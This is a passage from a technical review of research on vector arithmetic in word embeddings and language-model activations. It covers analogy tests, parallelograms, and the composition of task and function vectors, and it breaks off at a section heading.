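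Levy and Goldberg (2014) supplied the third step for word2vec by showing that its training in effect fits dot products to PMI minus a constant, which cancels in the subtraction. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the result is exact if the ratios match exactly and the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce every PMI value, a case that Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) worked out. In practice, the ratios match only roughly and embeddings have far fewer dimensions.

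Arora and colleagues (2016) tried to explain why the rule holds despite these approximations. They modeled text as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which words near the current position are more likely to appear, and assumed that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that an even spread would make all the main dimensions of the PMI table equally strong, whereas in real text their strengths vary widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019) instead treated the pair "king" and "woman" as a paraphrase of the pair "queen" and "man". Their proof includes error terms for inexact paraphrasing and for statistical dependence between the words in each pair.

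Korchinski and colleagues explain the analogies by treating a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or not. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together, independently of the others. Logarithms turn these products into sums, so a word's vector becomes a constant plus a separate contribution from each attribute. The parallelogram is then exact, however strong each attribute is. Vectors built from the raw ratios instead of their logarithms also contain products of attributes, and the analogies break down as the number of dimensions increases. On Wikipedia text, vectors built from the logarithms also solved more analogies. Concepts that add on a logarithmic scale may interact on another scale, as with steering effects.

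This model also explains why accuracy hardly changed when Korchinski and colleagues took each relation in turn and deleted every co-occurrence of its paired words from the Wikipedia counts. The evidence that a king is male comes from thousands of other words, not from sentences that mention kings and queens together. But the model assumes that attributes act independently, and words with several meanings, such as "bank," don't fit it well.

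*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes how this structure develops during training. It solves a close approximation of word2vec's training exactly, using only the statistics of the text. In this solution, the model learns independent groups of directions one at a time until it runs out of dimensions. The strongest directions in Wikipedia correspond to topics, and the solution also describes how directions for more abstract concepts emerge.

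Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks that learn two concepts at once, such as shape and color. The vector from circle to square may be different for red objects and blue ones, and they tracked the cosine similarity α between the two. In a simple two-layer network without nonlinearities, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ is the strength of the interaction between shape and color in the input data, relative to the strength of shape, and ν₂ is the same ratio for the outputs that the network learns to produce. For example, if ν₁ is 1 and ν₂ is 0.04, then α is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the directions become exactly parallel. Whether the directions are parallel therefore depends on the data and the task, and an interaction in both leaves an interaction in the learned vectors. Yang and colleagues also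 proved that two common nonlinearities make the directions less parallel, and found evidence of this in Google's language model Gemma 4.

Some concepts should not produce parallelograms. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this places the months on a closed loop, and they found such loops in word embeddings and large language models. On a perfect circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so adding the January-to-February offset to July lands near June, not August. "One month later" is a regular relation, but it is a rotation, so no single vector can represent it for every month.

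### Parallelograms in human analogies

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram rule as a theory of human reasoning, but it does not predict people's answers very well. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected more than 26,000 human answers to 846 analogy questions. The rule tended to capture the most common answers, but simpler rules did better over all the answers. One such rule ranks words only by their similarity to the third word in the analogy.

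Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (March 2026) proposed in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that the fault lay with people's answers, not the parallelogram rule. People may recognize a good analogy without being able to think of one. The researchers gave the same 846 questions to six language models, 40 times each, and had 390 people rate from 1 to 7 how well human and model answers preserved the relation. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters gave the models' answer "shock" 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos," 5.62.

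Five of the six models scored significantly higher than people on average, though the largest difference was only 0.18 points. The models' advantage came mostly from a long tail of weak human answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answer to each question, no model was significantly better than people overall, and two were slightly worse. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers when those answers fit the parallelogram in GloVe vectors better than the human answers did (a standardized effect of about 0.2). They showed no such preference when the models' answers were more similar to the third word.

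This supports the parallelogram more as a description of good analogies than as an account of how people or models produce them. The models' answers, like people's, were still easier to predict from similarity to the third word than from the parallelogram. Similarity ranked 89 percent of the models' answers in the top 0.1 percent of GloVe's vocabulary (about 2,200 words), while the parallelogram ranked 86 percent there. How closely an answer fit the parallelogram's prediction also correlated only weakly with its rating, at 0.16, or 0.24 after Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms.

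They also looked for parallelograms inside four of the language models. Parallelogram fit in the models' internal vectors for isolated words predicted ratings much less well than fit in GloVe, with effects between 0.03 and 0.09 compared with 0.19. A language model can give answers that form parallelograms in GloVe without showing the same geometry in its own activations, so arithmetic on hidden states needs separate tests.

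### From word vectors to activations

Experiments that add vectors to activations need baselines like Linzen's. If a prompt about a restaurant already makes a positive answer likely, researchers may credit a positive-sentiment vector for an answer the model would have given anyway. Testing the same prompt with no vector and with a random vector guards against this. Researchers who look for the nearest word to a computed activation should also report the results when the input words are allowed as answers. Because accuracy depends so much on the relation, success with analogies about capitals is weak evidence that adding vectors will work for behaviors such as brevity or flattery.

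A word-analogy search replaces the computed point with the nearest word, which hides errors. In the example with dogs, the arithmetic gave (1, 7) and the correct vector was (2, 6), but the answer still counted as fully correct. By contrast, when someone adds a vector to an activation, the rest of the network runs on the exact result, including any error, and its nonlinear layers can shrink or enlarge that error. Even if activations formed a perfect parallelogram, which would show that the vectors add, the network's responses to them might not add.

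## Does analogy arithmetic work on the hidden states of language models?

"Hidden state" is another name for an activation. An activation encodes much besides a word's meaning, such as the word's spelling and the model's prediction of what comes next. Adding and subtracting activations combines all of this information, so the results depend heavily on how researchers process the activations first.

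### A capital-city vector inside GPT-2

Early evidence came from GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that seemed to do the arithmetic itself. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked it for the capital of Poland after one worked example. They applied the model's final step to the activation after every layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. "Poland" was the top word for several layers, until "Warsaw" replaced it at layer 19. The feed-forward network at that layer made this change by adding a single vector to the residual stream.

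If that vector means "capital of," it should also work for other countries. Merullo and colleagues gave the model the repeating sequence "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free," which leads it to predict "China" next. When they replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward networks with the saved vector, the top prediction became "Beijing." Across all the countries they tried, the correct capital was the top prediction 21.3 percent of the time, and its average rank rose from about tenth to about third. A vector for capitalizing a word succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, and one for forming the past tense did so 7.8 percent of the time.

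These rates are low, but each vector came from a single prompt, and the correct answer had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, including the input word. The most common failure, in about 37 percent of the capital cases, was that the vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalization vector worked well and the other two worked only weakly.

Merullo and colleagues also subtracted the capitalization vector and concluded that this makes words lowercase. The evidence for this is weaker, because subtracting the vector lowered accuracy even when the right answers were lowercase, though by less than adding it did.

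The pattern of an input word followed by its answer appeared for "able" and "unable," but not when the model had to name an animal's kind, a person's nationality or a country's language, where several inputs share an answer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found a related two-part process in models trained on artificial analogies. Relations had to line up in the embedding space, and attention and additions to the residual stream then applied them. This ability emerged later in training than memorization.

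### Separating meaning from spelling

Merullo and colleagues used a vector the model had already computed for a relation. Feucht and colleagues instead ran the classic analogy test on activations. They proposed that irrelevant information in an activation spoils the arithmetic. An invented example with three coordinates shows how this can happen.

| Word | Country (0) or capital (1) | Location | Spelling |
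|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Beijing | 1 | 7 | −2 |

Athens − Greece + China gives (1, 7, 5). This is 7.0 away from Beijing but only 4.1 away from China, so the search returns China, one of the input words. Without the spelling coordinate, the result is (1, 7), which matches Beijing exactly.

Feucht and colleagues used the weights of Llama-2-7b to separate information about a word's meaning from information about its spelling, since real activations have no labeled coordinates for either. Some of the model's attention heads copy words from earlier in the prompt. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, and token induction heads copy its literal tokens. Each head has two weight matrices whose product determines what the head extracts from an activation and adds to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues summed these products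 over the top 80 concept heads to get one matrix, L, and multiplied every activation by it. They built a second matrix from the top 80 token heads.

They then put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens," and recorded the activation at the word's last token. For every two pairs of words, they computed a sum such as L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China and checked whether the nearest candidate was the expected one, in this case L·Beijing. For semantic analogies like this one, accuracy was 80 percent with the concept matrix and 47 percent with raw activations. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model's own answers after five worked examples.

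The 80 percent score is not comparable with the scores for word embeddings. Keeping the input words among the candidates made the test harder than the early word2vec tests, but limiting the candidates to words in the same task, rather than a vocabulary of 82,000, made it easier. The 80 percent can be fairly compared with the 47 percent because both used the same candidates.

The best matrix depended on the relation. The concept matrix worked better for capitals and family words, while the token matrix worked better for spelling changes such as code to coding. Noun plurals worked with either. Verb forms such as search and searches worked only with the token matrix, possibly because that ending marks grammatical agreement more than meaning. As a control, Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of all the heads, which did worse on most tasks, though not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.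 They could also keep only the 256 strongest of each matrix's 4,096 directions without losing accuracy.

Analogy arithmetic still did poorly on some tasks. It did worse on present participles, such as look and looking, than on capitals, although participles seem simpler. The wrong answers were often input words, a failure Linzen had found in word embeddings too. The arithmetic also failed on many of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used for function vectors, including matching national parks to their states.

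Sentences with a fixed structure give a cleaner test because the researcher knows what each activation should contain. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, generated sentences of the form "the doctor will help the chef" from 77 occupations and 5 verbs, and recorded the activation at the period. If this activation is the sum of a constant and separate contributions from the subject, verb and object, then changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" gives the same offset in every sentence. Parallelograms are then exact, as in Korchinski and colleagues' model of word attributes.

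A sum of this kind explained 64 to 74 percent of the variance in three language models, and 90 to 94 percent in three models trained to turn text into a single vector. The same sentence always gives the same activation, so the unexplained variance must come from interactions between the words or from imperfect fitting. These analogies are also easier than the one about Beijing because both pairs swap the same two words, whereas the Beijing analogy requires applying "capital of" from Greece to a different country.

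### Relations that no offset can represent

"Opposite" is a limiting case. If one offset v led from every word to its opposite, then

possible + v = impossible, and impossible + v = possible.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives possible + 2v = possible, so v is zero and the two words have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues gave this as their reason for not expecting high accuracy on opposites. The argument applies to any symmetric relation, including synonymy, because the parallelogram rule then requires a − b = b − a, which means a = b.

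The argument holds only if the word pairs run in both directions. The word2vec set always lists the plain word first, as in "likely" and "unlikely," so a single offset for "add a negative prefix" could fit all of its pairs, and the argument can't explain poor accuracy on that set. It applies fully to antonyms such as "wish" and "regret," which have no natural order.

Many-to-one relations cause a similar problem, because an exact offset requires all inputs with the same answer to have the same vector. If Balzac + v = French and Hugo + v = French, then Balzac = Hugo. One-to-many relations, such as US states and their cities, fail in the same way.

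A nearest-neighbor search can succeed even if these equations don't hold exactly. Balzac and Hugo can have different vectors as long as adding v brings each closer to "French" than to "German." A matrix like L can help by discarding most of what distinguishes the two writers. The search could then get from either writer to "French," but not from "French" back to a particular writer. This doesn't work for opposites, because in a subspace where "possible" and "impossible" coincide, the search can't distinguish the answer from the starting word.

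Multiplying by a matrix can represent a two-way relation, which adding the same vector each time can't. For example, a matrix that flips the sign of the second coordinate turns (3, 1) into (3, −1) and back again. Tests on facts suggest that models may need an operation like this. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found no reusable offset between the activations for a fact and those for its reverse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) compared three ways to model a relation in a small model's activations: an offset, a matrix applied to the subject, and a matrix that scores how well a subject and an object go together. The scoring matrix fitted well in the middle layers of a model that could answer questions about a fact in both directions.

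In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) looked for two matrices per relation that map a word and its partner to the same vector only if the two are related. They found an exact fit for every relation between forms of a word, such as plurals, but not for facts or for relations such as part and whole. The exact fits are weak evidence of linearity, because with 100 to 200 word pairs and at least 600 dimensions for each pair, an exact fit would normally exist even for words paired one to one at random.

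The failures are more informative. Take three true pairs: India and Hindi, India and English, Britain and English. If we write each pair as one long vector, then

(India, Hindi) − (India, English) + (Britain, English) = (Britain, Hindi).

Any pair of matrices that accepts the first three must also accept the false fourth. So a relation with overlapping answers can't be linear even in this broader sense, however good the word vectors are.

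Models also represent some relations more consistently than others. Cao, Yamada and colleagues found in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) that models encode the properties of symmetric relations, such as antonymy, less well than those of asymmetric ones. They also describe a 2025 study by Proietti and Lenci, who found a part-whole direction in Llama-2-7b only for certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

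### Predicting answers one direction at a time

Feucht and colleagues chose their subspaces from the model's weights. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for them in the activations. They gave six models 200 prompts for each of six tasks, with five worked examples per prompt in the form "Q: France A: Paris." Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave them 30 directions that captured 40 to 90 percent of the variance in the activations. Along each direction, they fitted

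answer = α · query + β · separator + γ,

where the query is the activation at "France," the separator is the activation at the colon after "A," and the answer is the activation at "Paris." The parallelogram rule is the special case in which α is 1 and the rest is constant.

The three best fits over all layers and directions explained an average of at least 85 percent of the variance in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The lowest average was 65 percent. Shuffling the answers reduced the averages to 1 or 2 percent.

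They also tested whether these directions affect the models' answers by doubling the components of the last colon's hidden state along the three best directions at five middle layers. In three models, this changed the answer on at least 96 percent of prompts. In Gemma 3, it changed about 70 percent of answers on two tasks but only 9 percent on the third. A change of the same size along the three worst directions changed 0 to 25 percent of answers.

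So the best directions clearly matter, but the fits don't show that the models add the query to the separator. The fits are best in the later layers, where the activation at the colon may already contain the model's prediction of the answer. That activation alone could then predict the answer well, with α near zero. This would explain why the many-to-one relation from people to their sports gives some of the best fits.

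The equation is also more flexible than an offset. With α = −1 it can represent antonyms, since answer = −query + constant can map each word in a pair to the other. A good fit also requires predicting only one coordinate of the answer, using the best of hundreds of layer-direction combinations. Feucht and colleagues had to find the right word, which is much harder.

### Building a monoid from its parts

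A stricter test uses mathematical concepts, because many are defined exactly in terms of others. The positive whole numbers under addition form a semigroup, which is a set with an operation for which the grouping of terms doesn't matter. Including zero, which changes nothing when added, makes the set a monoid, which is a semigroup with an identity element. Including the negative whole numbers too makes it a group, which is a monoid with inverses.

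If concepts added like vectors, the vector for monoid would equal the vector for semigroup plus the vector for identity element. The difference between the vectors for group and monoid would also equal the difference for any other pair that differs only by inverses, such as abelian group and commutative monoid (the versions in which order doesn't matter).

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) tested weaker versions of both predictions in four models. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each of 201 concepts. Each concept's vector was the average activation at the end of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. This is a difference in means, like most steering vectors.

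The first test allowed any weights. For monoid, it found the x and y that bring x · semigroup + y · identity element closest to the monoid vector, and measured the share of that vector's squared length that the combination explains. Over 14 structures, the share was about 0.2, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The cosine similarities, which are the square roots of these shares, were about 0.45 for the right ingredients and 0.35 to 0.41 for random concepts. A structure's own ingredients beat those of another structure only about 60 percent of the time.

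In the second test, Gangloff compared the offsets for 21 pairs of structures that differ by one requirement, such as inverses or commutativity. Offsets that add the same requirement had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06, so they were almost at right angles. For different requirements, the average was 0.005 to 0.014. Vectors built only from the texts' word counts did better, with 0.17 for the same requirement.

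The samples are small and the vectors are noisy, so noise might hide a shared offset. The similarity between vectors from two halves of a concept's texts is only about 0.70. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that 70 percent of a vector's squared length is signal and that the true vectors for monoid and group have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which is typical of a concept and its parent in these data. Subtracting one vector from the other then leaves 2 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.28 of signal and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of noise. Even if two true offsets were identical, their measured similarity would be only about 0.28/0.88 = 0.32. The actual results are five to ten times lower than that.

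One offset partly worked for steering. When Gangloff added the difference between group and monoid to a model that was writing about monoids, the activations for the resulting text moved toward group and away from monoid. Other offsets that add inverses had weak effects, and the offsets for commutativity and identity had no effect.

The models' activations contain more information about these structures than the original concept vectors capture. Gangloff also built vectors from questions such as "Is x a group?", using the activation at the name of the object x and subtracting the average for objects that don't belong. These vectors ranked a member above a non-member 82 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 44 to 52 percent for the original vectors, which is about chance. This test covered only membership, so it is still unknown whether better vectors would also add up the way definitions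 do.

### One space or several

The results for capitals and for monoids differ too much to be noise. By the earlier calculation, a search that can return the input words succeeds only when two offsets of equal length have a cosine similarity above 0.5. Feucht and colleagues got 80 percent accuracy, so most of their offsets must have been well aligned, while Gangloff's were nearly orthogonal.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Feucht and colleagues used single words in identical phrases and transformed the activations, while Gangloff averaged over whole texts without such a transformation. "Capital of" may also be a more consistent relation in ordinary text than "has inverses." Applying the concept matrix to mathematical terms would help separate these explanations.

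The evidence indicates that for some relations, mostly one-to-one, offsets are similar enough to find the right word in a subspace suited to that kind of relation. A linear space of concepts would require more, because every relation would have to be a fixed offset in a single set of vectors. Steering vectors are usually added to the full residual stream instead of a suited subspace, and Feucht and colleagues' accuracy in the full stream was 47 percent. Steering vectors also usually come from the same kind of averaging that Gangloff used.

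## Do task vectors add up to compound tasks?

Adding a single vector can make a model produce a word's opposite, even though no fixed offset can turn every word into its opposite. Todd and colleagues added a function vector for antonyms to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it single words without worked examples. GPT-J produced the right opposite for 48 percent of the words that it could handle with ten examples. The vector triggers a computation in later layers that finds the opposite, rather than turning "possible" into "impossible" by itself. Most of the effect disappeared when Todd and colleagues added vectors more than about two-thirds of the way through the network, presumably because too few layers remained.

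Adding two task vectors is therefore a different test from word arithmetic. The sum has to make the model combine both tasks, but it doesn't have to land near the vector for the right answer.

### From worked examples to a vector

A task vector should contain the rule shown by the examples, not the answer to a particular question, so Hendel and colleagues took theirs from prompts that ended in an unrelated query. In another test, they kept examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 percent of the time, so the vector mostly overrode the examples.

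Todd and colleagues build a function vector in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts with worked examples of a task, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Run the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
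3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise. For GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448.
4. For each task, add up the average outputs of the chosen heads. The total is the function vector.

They usually add the function vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. Over six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. Adding the average of the whole activation instead raised it only to 9.5 percent, so the choice of attention heads matters. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, function vectors raised accuracy from 8 to 84 percent.

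### Three kinds of compound

"Doing both tasks" can mean three things. In a sequence, the output of one task is the input of the next. For example, "bogus" is changed to its opposite, "authentic," which is then translated into Spanish as "auténtico." With joint requirements, each task determines a different aspect of the answer, such as which item to take from a list and what to do with it. In a mixture, the model does one task or the other with some probability. Given "France," it might answer "Paris" half the time and "FRANCE" half the time.

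Joint requirements are the closest of the three to a short answer in French, and a mixture is the easiest to mistake for success.

### The capital of the last country

Todd and colleagues tested joint requirements. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France," the target task is to name the capital of the last country, Paris. They built its vector from three related tasks by the parallelogram rule:

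last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy.

Here "last-copy" means repeating the last item, and "first-capital" means naming the capital of the first item. If each vector is the sum of a position part and an operation part, the right-hand side is (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which leaves last + capital. Without the subtraction, the sum would also contain "first" and "copy," which conflict with the target.

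They did the same for seven other operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ten worked examples, with a function vector extracted directly from examples of the compound task, and with the vector composed from the other three.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J: examples | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: composed | Llama 2 70B: examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: composed |
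|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 32 | 15 | 60 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Capitalize the first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Company that makes a product | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 34 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 | 98 | 69 | 69 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

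In the larger model, the composed vector came within 8 points of the extracted one on every task. In GPT-J, it beat the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks. For capitals, it also beat the ten worked examples, 60 percent to 32. A vector that triggered "capital of" but picked a country at random from a list of five would be correct only about one time in five, so chance can't explain these scores.

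The results are less consistent than the best rows suggest. In Llama 2 13B, composing the vector for capitals lowered accuracy from 73 to 37 percent, although it raised accuracy in the smaller and larger models. Llama 2 70B could do the French task from examples, but the extracted vector reached only 13 percent accuracy. The composed vector reached 17 percent, which is little evidence about addition because even the extracted vector barely works for this compound task.

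Todd and colleagues suggest that the model may use separate mechanisms to pick a word and to transform it. If so, these compound tasks are a favorable case for adding vectors.

### Addition has no order

A plain sum of task vectors at one layer and one token cannot represent the order of the tasks, however well the vectors are extracted. Let u be the vector for "drop the last letter" and v the vector for "reverse the word." Since u + v = v + u, adding them in either order gives the same activation, and the rest of the network then computes the same answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the word "responsible." Dropping the last letter and then reversing gives "lbisnopser," while reversing first gives "elbisnopse." The sum can produce at most one of these.

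The argument doesn't apply to many compound tasks. For some, both orders give the same answer. If a list of countries ends with France, naming the capital of the last country gives Paris whether the model picks France first or converts the whole list to capitals first, so the success of Todd and colleagues doesn't conflict with the argument. For other tasks, only one order makes sense. To get from a book to its author's birth year, the model has to find the author first, so the vectors don't need to specify the order.

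The model's layers may also determine the order of the subtasks. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports, from 15 compound tasks, that models learn the two subtasks from a prompt at different depths and carry them out one after the other. If the task is to give the opposite of "fast" with a capital letter, a middle layer would hold "slow" and a later layer would turn it into "Slow." If the layers that find opposites always come before the layers that capitalize, a sum of the two vectors could trigger the right sequence. However, a fixed order helps with only one of the two sequences, so a model that always drops a letter before reversing would still get "reverse, then drop" wrong.

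A researcher can also supply the order by treating the two vectors differently instead of using the plain sum. Adding u at layer 10 and v at layer 15 differs from adding v at layer 10 and u at layer 15, and unequal strengths also break the symmetry. Either method might make the model run the tasks in the intended order, but neither guarantees it.

A direct test would need two tasks that the model can do in both orders. Dropping and reversing letters is a poor choice for small models, since Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters solved both the steps and the compound for fewer than ten of 2,946 words. Arithmetic looks more promising. Adding 100 to 922 and then doubling gives 2,044, while doubling first gives 1,944. A model that receives only the summed vector can't give 2,044 when the researcher wants one order and 1,944 when the researcher wants the other.

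### Opposites and synonyms in another language

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a plain sum of two vectors in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*. For each task, they used ten examples to search for the vector that made the right answers most probable, rather than averaging activations. Penalties kept most of the vector's entries near zero. They added the vectors at layer 4 of Llama 3 8B. To get French antonyms, they summed the antonym and French vectors, then compared the result with a vector optimized on ten examples of the compound task.

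| Compound | Sum: exact match (%) | Re-optimized: exact match (%) | Sum: accepted by GPT-4 (%) | Re-optimized: accepted by GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32 | 55 | 73 | 90 |
| German antonym | 24 | 55 | 31 | 72 |
| French synonym | 64 | 77 | 85 | 94 |
| German synonym | 60 | 78 | 90 | 98 |

The sum did worse than the re-optimized vector every time. It reached about 80 percent of that vector's exact-match score for synonyms, but only 43 to 59 percent for antonyms.

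The synonym scores are suspiciously high. The synonym vector alone produced the expected English synonym for 35 percent of words, yet adding the French vector to it produced the expected French synonym for 64 percent. This is probably because translating the original word often gives the expected answer. "Big" and "large" can both be "grand" in French, so an answer can be scored as correct even if the synonym vector had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues report no results for the French vector alone on this task, which would have shown whether this explanation is right. The antonym scores are better evidence because a translation of the original word would be wrong.

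The order argument doesn't apply here either, because "big" ends up as "petit" whether it first becomes "small" or "grand." So the positive results for sums of task vectors come from compounds in which order doesn't matter.

### Half of one task and half of the other

Combining two task vectors can also produce a mixture. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, first showed a mixture with prompts. They shuffled together 20 examples of each of several tasks, such as naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in capital letters. They then gave the model a new country and recorded the probability of each task's answer. In all four sets of tasks, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B typically gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The probabilities were often uneven, though. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability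 to capitals, even though each task had the same number of examples.

A model can split its probability between two tasks' answers without having seen mixed prompts in training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to copy one character out of eight, and all the examples in a training prompt copied the same position. When they gave it prompts in which half the examples copied the second character and half the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 50 percent.

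They found that combining task vectors can reproduce the effect. If u and v are the vectors for two tasks, the combination is λu + (1 − λ)v, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, this is the plain sum at half strength. As a rough model of the mixture, they propose adding up the probabilities that each task alone would give, weighted by how likely each task is. For two tasks, this is

P(answer) ≈ w · P(answer | task A) + (1 − w) · P(answer | task B),

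where w is the weight the model gives to task A. Suppose A is naming the capital, B is writing the name in capital letters, w is 0.5 and the model does both tasks perfectly. For "France," the probabilities are then 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.5 for "FRANCE." The answer that combines the tasks, "PARIS," gets zero, because neither task alone would produce it.

So the vectors' effects on probabilities can add almost perfectly even when the model never gives the compound answer. Studies of summed task vectors need to score the compound answer, as Todd and colleagues did, and it would help to report how often the model did only one of the tasks.

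### A task vector as one blended example

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a task vector acts like a single worked example whose input is a weighted sum of the original inputs and whose output is a weighted sum of the original outputs.

They derive the consequences in a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step. Each example is a pair of vectors, x for the input and y for the output. Apart from a scaling factor, a single layer predicts the answer to a new query q by comparing it with each example's input:

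prediction = y₁(x₁ · q) + y₂(x₂ · q) + …

An example counts for more if its input resembles the query q. With only one blended example (x, y), the prediction is y(x · q), which is a multiple of y for every query. The matrix that maps queries to predictions therefore has rank one.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let lowercase "a" be (1, 0) and uppercase "A" be (0, 1), and let the task be to switch case in both directions. The matrix for this task has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It swaps the two vectors and has rank two. Two separate examples, a → A and A → a, produce this matrix. Blending them with equal weights gives one example with input (1, 1) and output (1, 1), whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This matrix sends both letters to (1, 1), halfway between "a" and "A," so the output favors neither case.

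Other weights don't help. If a rank-one matrix maps x to y and y to x, both vectors lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and has to return x, so c is 1 or −1. The only possible two-way mappings are therefore copying (y = x) and reversing the sign (y = −x).

The same algebra shows why two task vectors might not add. Suppose u is the blended example (x₁, y₁) and v is (x₂, y₂). Their sum is the example (x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂), which predicts

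(y₁ + y₂)((x₁ + x₂) · q) = y₁(x₁ · q) + y₂(x₂ · q) + y₁(x₂ · q) + y₂(x₁ · q).

The first two terms are the effects of u and v alone. The last two are interaction terms, in which each task's output responds to the other task's input. Their sum is zero for every query only in special cases, such as when the two outputs cancel and the two inputs are equal.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by combining tasks with their inverses. For example, a prompt for the two-way case task might contain a → A, B → b and c → C, followed by D. All vectors came from prompts with ten examples.

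| Two-way task | Vector, one direction (%) | Vector, other direction (%) | Worked examples, both (%) | Vector, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
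| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 | 98 |

The case task gives the clearest result. The vector worked in each direction separately, and the model was perfect in both when given worked examples. The two-way vector usually produced the right letter, but its case was close to random. Copying succeeded, as predicted, and so did antonyms, which Dong and colleagues explain by treating opposites as vectors with opposite signs. The results for French and the past tense are weaker evidence because the model struggled with those tasks even when given examples.

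However, the rank-one limit can't literally describe real models. A rank-one matrix's outputs all lie along one direction, so it couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet one vector did this with 91 percent accuracy. The tests better support a looser version of the theory, in which a task vector gives the model about as much information as one example and the model fills in the rest from training. Under this version, a blend of "a → A" and "B → b" is ambiguous.

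Even the looser version fits only some of the data. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69 percent on factual tasks with a task vector and no examples, about the same as with one worked example (70 percent). On grammatical and similar tasks, it scored 85 percent with the vector and only 56 percent with one example.

Using several task vectors might help if one holds too little information. Dong and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model four worked examples and replaced the activation at every arrow with a different task vector. Accuracy on two-way tasks was 73 percent, compared with 70 percent for a vector at the last arrow only and 67 percent for the examples alone. The gain is small, and it comes from keeping the vectors at separate tokens instead of adding them together.

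### Can the model do the compound without vectors?

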